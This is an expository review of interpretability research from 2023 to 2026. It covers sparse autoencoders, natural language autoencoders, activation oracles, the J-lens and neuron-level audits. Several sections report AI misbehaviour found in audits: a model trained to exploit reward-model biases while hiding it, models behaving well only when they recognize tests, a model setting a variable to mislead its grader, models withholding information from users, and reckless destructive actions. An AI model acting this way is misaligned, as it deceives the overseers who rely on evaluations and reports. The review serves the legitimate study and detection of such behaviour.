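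Separately, he said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He compared this to an MRI scan. The company's goal is several years earlier than this forecast. By his dates, powerful AI could arrive three to nine years before interpretability becomes that reliable. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability, but that would cover only part of the gap.

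As of October 2026 the deadline hasn't passed, and Anthropic's progress toward the goal is hard to judge because the essay doesn't define "most" or "reliably". A fair test would run the tools on a large and varied set of models with known problems, and measure how many problems they detect and how often they raise false alarms. Amodei's main evidence was that researchers had learned to find millions of features and trace circuits within about a year. That is fast progress, but it doesn't show how many problems they could detect. A month before the essay, Anthropic's own researchers had warned against relying on attribution graphs for a safety audit.

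### The case against reverse-engineering

A month after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks and a co-author argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the field had the wrong target. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a large model, whose weights fill terabytes, into an explanation short enough to grasp. If someone could, the model itself could presumably have been much smaller. A shorter explanation would also leave out the rare cases, where many of the risks are.

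A long explanation can still work if people only need to consult one part at a time, so the point about length is weaker than it looks. The point about rare cases has better support. In Google DeepMind's study, the SAE's reconstruction was nearly as good as the original on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unusual ones.

AI Frontiers also cites the field's record and calls its returns "roughly nonexistent". Some of its evidence is sound, such as the Chinchilla study, which took months and produced an explanation that partly failed when the answer labels changed. But it also counts saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a decision and aren't meant to reverse-engineer the network. And it leaves out practical successes such as the better image classifier that Zeiler and Fergus built after looking at AlexNet's filters.

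Hendrycks prefers representation engineering, a method he helped develop that works with patterns across many neurons. The success of linear probes supports this preference to some extent, since they also read a direction from the whole layer. But his objection about rare cases applies to representation engineering too, since steering vectors can fail when a prompt is reworded.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, replies that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers can run experiments on a network that would be impossible on an animal, but having easy access to its parts doesn't shorten the explanation of how it works.

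### Judging research by tasks

In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped aiming to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Instead, it would pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and can be done on current models. It would try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probes, and develop new ones only if those failed.

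Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers had fixed a test on a current production model while understanding very little of how the model worked.

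The example supports the claim that partial understanding can be useful. The 8% figure is less certain, because nobody knows the true rate and subtracting a vector may change a model in other ways. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty.

The team's own history supports using proxy tasks. The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error in SAEs without learning much about what SAEs were good for, and it learned more from the test on harmful prompts. That test also shows how a proxy can mislead. Smith and colleagues had assumed that a good SAE would beat a linear probe on new kinds of prompts, but after seeing the results they were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should. If a perfect SAE need not win, the test is better evidence about which detector to use than about how well SAEs represent a model's concepts.

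A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin as examples. Nanda and his colleagues allow open-ended research but aim to limit it to about two weeks before looking for a task that can validate it.

### Small circuits at a high price

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had worked on the GPT-4 autoencoder, defended the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post from the same period. He argues that future AI will probably differ a lot from current models, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working, or to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works. He also thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests they can devise,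 so they use weaker tests and can gradually make them harder.

His best evidence comes from networks that he and his colleagues trained to be easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most weights forced to be exactly zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

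Gao compares these results with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2022 for choosing between "Mary" and "John". That circuit's attention heads have 1,664 channels in total, while the new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, as Gao partly acknowledges, because Wang and colleagues had to work with a model that was already trained. He also writes that neurons chosen at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

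Sparse networks need much more computation than dense ones. If only 1% of a network's weights can differ from zero, its weight matrix must be 100 times as large to have the same number of working connections, and ordinary chips take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Gao concedes that the approach can't scale to frontier models. His nearer goal is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and he hopes that studying it would show how to build the next one. Google DeepMind sees no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models.

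One possible way to use less compute is to train a small sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. The sparse model could then help explain the dense one, perhaps for a narrow range of behaviour. A commenter on Gao's post doubts that complete explanations are possible even then, because to be sure why a model gave one answer, a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in it. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, which took over when researchers disabled the main ones, show that hidden structure is a practical problem.

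Later studies of sparse networks have also used small models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. The dense models used for comparison included the smallest Pythia, which has 70 million parameters.

In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which only 8 can be active at a time. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. When those 11 were removed, "eat" kept about 20% of its original probability, so other neurons could produce part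 of the prediction. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the 95% level.

Because the active neurons in this model are known, it can also be used to test other methods. One test measured how well an SAE and a transcoder recovered the directions that the neurons write to the residual stream. The average similarity to the closest match was 0.47 for the SAE and 0.71 for the transcoder, where 1 is a perfect match. This favours transcoders, which are used in attribution graphs, although the transcoder recovered the directions only approximately, even in a very small model.

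Korznikov and colleagues think larger interpretable models may be possible, because widening the layers made up for the loss of accuracy. Their model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as a dense one that predicted the stories equally well. The extra neurons might be unnecessary if the neurons of ordinary networks are already readable, as other researchers claimed in October 2026.

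## Reading the internal states of production models before release (2025–2026)

While researchers argued over what interpretability was for, Anthropic began using it on new models before releasing them. It had tried this in March 2025 with a test model. One group of researchers trained a hidden fault into the model, and other teams had to find it. A month later, Amodei reported that more than one team had succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

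### A model with a hidden objective

The test model was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, its makers first trained it on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

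To pass, an auditor had to discover that the model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them. Noticing the chocolate, which was only a symptom, was not enough.

In a later version of the exercise, AI agents did the auditing. They could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training text lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that SAEs may work partly as a complicated search engine for incriminating training data. Such a search would still help a developer, who has the data, but it is less impressive than reading an objective out of the model itself, and it may not work for a fault that no document describes.

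### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized

Developers publish a safety report, or system card, with most major models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, contains what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release.

The audit dealt mainly with a problem in Anthropic's own tests. As training went on, the model wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and models that write this rarely go on to do anything harmful. Its good test results might therefore not carry over to real use. Discarding the transcripts in which the model mentioned a test would not necessarily have solved the problem, because the model might also recognize a test without mentioning it.

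The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one training snapshot and checked that it reconstructed activations from other snapshots equally well. They then ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, a feature for fake or suspicious content had risen most. The researchers measured activations only on the prompts in these scenarios, so the increase couldn't reflect something the model had written about being in a test. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text, and AI safety discussions were among the top ten on other misconduct tests.

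The researchers next subtracted such directions from the model's activations, in the experiment that Google DeepMind later cited as an example of useful partial understanding. They tried 14 directions, of which ten were SAE features and four were differences between contrasting prompts. On 100 scenarios, the unmodified model mentioned a test more than 80% of the time, and subtracting any of the 14 directions made such mentions rarer. Misbehaviour rose from zero to about 8% in the worst case, which is the rise Google DeepMind cited. Most directions raised it to between 1 and 5% or left it at zero.

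A strong enough disturbance might make any model misbehave, so the researchers also subtracted ten random SAE features at the same strength. None caused misbehaviour. This is a good control for the SAE features, but a weaker one for the directions from contrasting prompts, because Anthropic didn't match their strength to that of the random features.

The effect also depended on the test. Misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes. In 1,000 answers that an earlier snapshot gave without any intervention, the features only weakly predicted which answers would be bad among those that didn't mention a test. The features therefore influence behaviour somewhat, but explain little of it.

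Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests accounted for part of the model's apparent improvement over its predecessors. Even with the worst direction subtracted, the model misbehaved no more than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. None of the features that had risen concerned deception or secrecy, though Anthropic called these experiments "far from airtight". It needed more realistic tests. Anthropic added that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests probably wouldn't justify confidence about its behaviour in the real world.

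Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 included another suppression experiment and a study of deception by omission. According to a summary of the document, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), the testers let the model search for information that the user wouldn't see, and planted fake results reporting that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model sometimes kept this news from the user. The researchers then monitored the model's features.

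Anthropic also says it chose the level of safeguards for the release based on automated evaluations, trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, and outside testing. Interpretability played at most an indirect part. Anthropic cited an alignment audit to argue that the model was safe enough to act with some autonomy, but the result it used from the audit was a low rate of misaligned behaviour.

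### Oracles that answer questions

With SAEs, somebody has to work out what each feature means before it is of any use. Several newer tools produce words directly.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in plain English, then writes an answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models and tested them on problems very different from their training examples. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training data has three parts: conversations with questions about them, classification tasks with two possible answers, and ordinary text where the oracle predicts the words before or after the activations it receives. In the first two, researchers know the right answer because they know the text that produced the activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding more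 kinds of data consistently improved the oracles.

One demonstration used a model trained to play the game Taboo, in which it had to lead the user to the word "tree" without writing it. The oracle identified both this aim and the word from the model's activations.

Such a success is hard to interpret, however. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from the text alone. In a game of Taboo, the hints are meant to reveal the word, so a good guesser who had read them would also guess "tree". To show that an oracle reads more than the text from the activations, researchers need cases in which the answer can't be inferred from the text.

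The question itself can also cause an oracle to answer wrongly. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked why a model had given a particular answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about memorable brand names. Training the oracles on a single narrow set of questions probably made these problems worse.

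### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, works without a question. Like an SAE, it rewrites an activation in a form from which one can recover the original, but here the form is a few short paragraphs of English. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces its own version of the activation. Training minimizes the average of

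‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to a smaller error more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result by

1 − error / error from always guessing the average activation

If the guess has an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's average error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The finished NLAs score between 0.6 and 0.8.

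The procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score went up. The researchers prevented this mainly by starting both models as copies of the model under study and first training them on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This initial training alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the later descriptions keep the style of the summaries. The prompt asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of the text, which the researchers acknowledge introduces biases they haven't studied carefully.

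To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, the researchers paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that mentioned vodka got an answer in Russian, but the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. This is the best of the published cases because the descriptions helped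 the researchers find a fault that could be confirmed without them.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator-like tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this interpretation. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem, and it outweighed a feature for the tool's result.

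Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, was told in training not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions of its internal states presented the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model never wrote that this was its purpose.

The researchers used a simpler case in Opus 4.6 to test whether readings like this one are related to behaviour. They asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model gave odd numbers more often than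 when they added a random vector. The edit changed only what the model would gain from even numbers, so it can't have worked by simply promoting odd ones. But the model's preference for even numbers was fragile, and the experiment apparently can't be repeated through Anthropic's public interface.

### When the description is wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions often make false claims about the text the model is reading. When the model read a passage on Korean historical records, for example, a description named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

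All of this concerns claims that a person can check against the text, which isn't possible for the claims an auditor cares about, such as that the model sees something as a trick. The rules of thumb may also hold for those claims, but nobody has shown this. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it can make its own inferences. If an activation showed only that the model was reading about blackmail at an office, the verbalizer might add that the scene looks like a safety test, since many such scenes are.

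To address this, the researchers varied how likely the model should be to suspect a test and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. When the researchers made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of a test moved the rate in the expected direction.

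That is fairly good evidence that the descriptions track something real, but it doesn't make the percentages meaningful. With 50 tokens sampled per transcript, a false alarm on one token in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The measure can also miss obvious cases. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure found less awareness of being tested than the model had expressed openly. Few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage, and even descriptions of the tokens next to an open statement didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare one evaluation or condition with another.

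### The hidden objective again

NLAs also did well on the model from the March 2025 exercise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, different combinations of tools. With only an NLA and the ability to talk to the model, the agent could discover that the model was exploiting biases it had learned about, even though the NLA's training text didn't include the invented Oxford documents. An SAE trained on similarly general text found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The SAE didn't reliably improve the agent's results.

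The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the model under investigation and so had already learned about the study. An auditor could start an NLA the same way for any model whose weights are available. A more worrying problem is that the results depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model described the exploitation of reward models, while one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose.

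A simple search also beat the more elaborate tools when the agent searched the right data. Given only the text from the first stage of training, the agent searched for "reward model", found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and gained nothing from the NLA. When it also had data from the later stages, it mostly searched that later data and did worse.

### The J-lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a tool that returns a list of single words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Researchers don't train it. They calculate, for each layer ℓ, how a small change in the residual stream affects the stream at the last layer, and average the result over 1,000 prompts and over the current and all later tokens:

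J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The result is one matrix per layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last step, which turns the final stream into a score for every token:

scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling and W is its table of output weights. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point.

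An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the last step directly. Suppose the stream has two numbers, and in the last layer the first stands for "spider" and the second for "web". A middle layer produces (0, 2), which the logit lens decodes as "web". But if the later layers usually move the second number into the first position, J turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), which the J-lens decodes as "spider". This correction lets researchers read earlier layers, although the first third of the model remains mostly unreadable.

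Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate concepts the model could talk about in any context from those that happen to affect its next word in a single context. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists contained words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, they included "halfway" and "done" while the model counted to five. In safety tests they sometimes included "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for those words could bring out hidden misbehaviour. For a model trained to please biased reward models, the lists included "reward" and "bias".

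Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed everything the lens could read. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, which supports their claim that these directions carry reasoning. The experiment also limits what an auditor can conclude from a list with nothing suspicious in it, because, according to Anthropic's own summary, most of what a language model does doesn't involve this part of the activations.

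The J-lens can't invent a story as a verbalizer can, because it computes every score with a fixed calculation. But a person interpreting its list of words still can, since "leverage" may refer to a plan for blackmail or to a company's debts. In its basic form, the lens also misses concepts that need more than one token. Outsiders can check at least the method, since Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. They can also check the method behind NLAs, which Anthropic released for several open models with Neuronpedia's help. Lin and Chanin (2026) introduced them on Neuronpedia in *Natural Language Autoencoders*.

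### What the findings did to releases

By spring 2026, Anthropic's system cards regularly included readings of internal states. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the company trained an SAE for Mythos Preview on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which features had caused a given action. The features had labels such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

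The most troubling published result came with Claude Opus 4.7 in April. According to the website allthings.how, suppressing the model's internal signs that it recognized a test increased its deceptive behaviour more than in earlier models. Anthropic acknowledged that it released the model without fully resolving this. It also had Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the alignment section, and the review noted that the team had worked under time pressure and that questions about these results remained open.

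In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal states indicated awareness that these actions were wrong. Testers had already seen the actions, but reading the internal states helped explain them. The explanation affects the remedy, because a clearer instruction may be enough if a model doesn't recognize that an action is out of bounds, but is less likely to help if it does.

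Anthropic often based its overall conclusions on comparisons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had rated very low, and that it shows no new worrying properties. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review, argues that some of that card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. One reason it gives is that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The NLA study has the same problem, because Claude models wrote the practice summaries, checked the descriptions for false claims and graded the audits, although people compared some of the grades with their own.

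When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

It is difficult to compare this record with those of other developers, because a company that publishes a short report may still have looked inside its model. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of Anthropic's 150-page document on that model, the blogger thezvi complains that Google's brief report on Gemini 3 Pro often mentions a test without giving the result, and that Anthropic's document sometimes does the same.

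### Monitoring a model and certifying it

The amount of computation these tools need determines which of them can monitor a model continuously. Linear probes, which are already in production systems, add very little computation per token. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Describing the activations for every token in a 10,000-token transcript would therefore mean generating 5 million tokens with a model as large as the one under study, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. Training an NLA also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone occupied 16 H100 chips for a day and a half. A developer can therefore use probes to monitor all traffic for known problems, and NLAs to investigate a few suspicious passages.

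Neither use certifies that a model is safe. An auditor would first have to know how often the method misses a fault, and the evidence for NLAs comes mostly from one model with one planted objective. A method that found 30 out of 30 planted faults could still miss almost one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level, and that estimate would apply only to real faults that resemble the planted ones.

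Some faults may not show up in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a model with an implanted backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may be unable to put that trigger into words even when other methods can detect it. The problem hadn't obviously arisen when Anthropic used NLAs in its audits, but an auditor who relied on them alone might not notice if it had.

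## The return to single neurons (2023–2026)

To study a model with sparse autoencoders, transcoders or natural language autoencoders, someone must first train a second network. Some researchers kept studying individual neurons, which are already part of the model. One obstacle was the labour required. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and a person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 25 working years.

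### GPT-4 as the reader

In May 2023 a team at OpenAI that included Steven Bills and Nick Cammarata gave the job to GPT-4. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* describes their procedure:

1. GPT-4 reads a few passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 then simulates the neuron. It receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
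3. A program scores the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose that a neuron's activations on the words "Carpathia", "reached", "Titanic" and "wreck" are 0, 0, 8 and 2. The explanation "the Titanic" might lead to predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 0, which gives a score of 0.97. The vaguer explanation "names of ships" might lead to predictions of 10, 0, 10 and 0, which gives a score of 0.46. Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in activations that the explanation captures, here 94% and 21%.

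GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's neurons, or 1.7%. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites this figure to show how few neurons have a simple meaning. OpenAI also tested models of several sizes and found that average scores fell as the models grew. But a low score can result from a neuron with no simple meaning, a poor explanation or an inaccurate simulation, and the procedure doesn't show which.

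In 2024 the nonprofit lab Transluce made such descriptions cheaper by training small open models to do the explaining and simulating in place of GPT-4. It published descriptions for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. In January 2026 Arora and colleagues reported that a language model's circuits are about as sparse in neurons as in SAE features. This removed one reason for training an SAE, to get a shorter list of parts to study, though a short list of neurons is of limited use if nobody can tell what each one does.

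### A cat, a car and a V

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata made the boldest claim for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers can study most of them directly, without first untangling them. Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. He had started the OpenAI project and co-written *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that introduced many in the field to superposition. His earlier work had helped make neurons look hopeless and, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, had left him pessimistic about further progress.

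His best-known example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now describes it as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables also activate it, but a dobermann's face does not.

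The new label covers photographs that "cats and cars" didn't, which counts in its favour. But in 2020 Olah and his co-authors, Cammarata among them, had considered and rejected the idea that the neuron detects a property shared by cats and cars, because its visualizations show whiskers, fur and shiny car bodies, none of which a plain V detector would need. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. The revised claim gives a reason for the mixture, which is weaker than saying there is no mixture.

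A single neuron is weak evidence either way. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this kind, each detecting a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He suggests finding them by describing a neuron without listing nouns.

Cammarata also withdraws the example that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car signal spreads across dog neurons in the next layer. He now says that no later neuron recovers the car signal from that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another circuit with the same structure.

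### Branches or knots

Cammarata proposes that one neuron comes to respond to unrelated inputs through recursive generalization, rather than to save space. In this account, a neuron starts by detecting one thing, and during training it comes to detect related things, then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

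The two explanations lead to different predictions. Under superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely occur at the same time, so which features end up together is close to arbitrary, and a network with fewer neurons should mix more unrelated features. Under recursive generalization, each new meaning should be close to an old one, and researchers should be able to see it branch off by comparing checkpoints.

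Cammarata's evidence for branching comes mostly from watching networks train. He retrained InceptionV1 in its original form, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and reports that they had grown into neighbouring territory. He also trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where the larger ones had one for each kind, but these neurons didn't combine unrelated things.

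Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things only because the observer doesn't see what those things have in common. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to web addresses in Base64 (a way of writing data as plain letters and digits) and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr".

The weakness of this kind of evidence is that a determined person can find a link between almost any two things. A useful control would be to invent neurons by pairing concepts at random, mix them unlabeled with the real ones, and measure how often the same interpreter finds a link. If the interpreter found one in half of the invented neurons, a rate of 90% for real neurons would mean much less than it seems to.

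### InceptionV1 with a readable last layer

When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He now blames the network's design, which made the later layers overflow, and the weak tools of the time, which made the result look worse. He reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret in a network with the same size and training data, but with design changes that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He has put the network online for others to browse.

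The result fits poorly with the human experiments of 2023, in which Zimmermann and colleagues found none of the newer designs easier to interpret than the original InceptionV1. The two findings could both be right, because Zimmermann's team averaged over units from the whole network, so an improvement in the last layers might barely have changed the average, and their participants spent only seconds on each task. Still, anyone could run the same test on the redesigned InceptionV1, and a clear gain in interpretability would be much better evidence than one researcher's judgement of his own network.

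### Two poles per neuron

The neurons in most current language models differ from the ones in image classifiers. Each computes two weighted sums of its input x, with weights g and u, and multiplies them after passing the first through a function called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The first sum therefore works as a gate. If it is 3 and the second sum is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the second sum is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds the opposite of its usual direction to the residual stream.

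*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a neuron's two poles as the positive and negative signs of its activation. The poles can do quite different things, so Cammarata counts them separately.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so that share would be between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. He also looked again at GPT-2 XL, the model from 2023. In a random sample of 500 neurons, about 70% have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points.

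He writes that he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and that a companion paper would give more detail. But that paper, which Goodfire published on 10 November, presents its results on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about an eightieth as many parameters as Kimi K3. Outsiders could check the claim about Kimi K3, because its weights are public, but they would need a great deal of hardware.

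### Why 1.7% and 90% are not like for like

*I Can See Everything*, which is broadly favourable to Cammarata's work, warns against concluding that the share of readable neurons rose from 1.7% to 90% in three years. The two figures differ in almost every respect.

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and measure different things. For GPT-2 XL, the new figure is 70%. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict fairly well from an explanation, while the 90% is the share of poles that seem to have one main function. In the Titanic example, a neuron described as responding to "names of ships" would pass the second test but fail the first.

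Counting poles instead of neurons also affects the result. If 90% of poles had one function, and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one function at each pole. Most of those neurons would still have two functions in total, so an older audit might have called them polysemantic.

The share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures also depends on how many of the weaker activations the researcher examines. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic that activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. In smaller samples where he considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He advises against relying on any single score and says he included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

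None of this accounts for the whole change. The 2023 explanations came from a weaker model that read a few passages, so much of the improvement on GPT-2 XL may well be real. To find out how much, someone would have to run the 2023 scoring procedure on the new descriptions.

### Predicting what a neuron will do

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to such a test. It studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters.

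They first tested how much of the neurons' activity matters. For each token, they kept only the most strongly active neurons and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. If the loss was 2 before the change, the right token becomes about 6% less probable on average. So the weak activations contribute something, but most of the effect comes from the extremes, roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range. This matters for interpretation because the strongest activations are also the easiest to describe.

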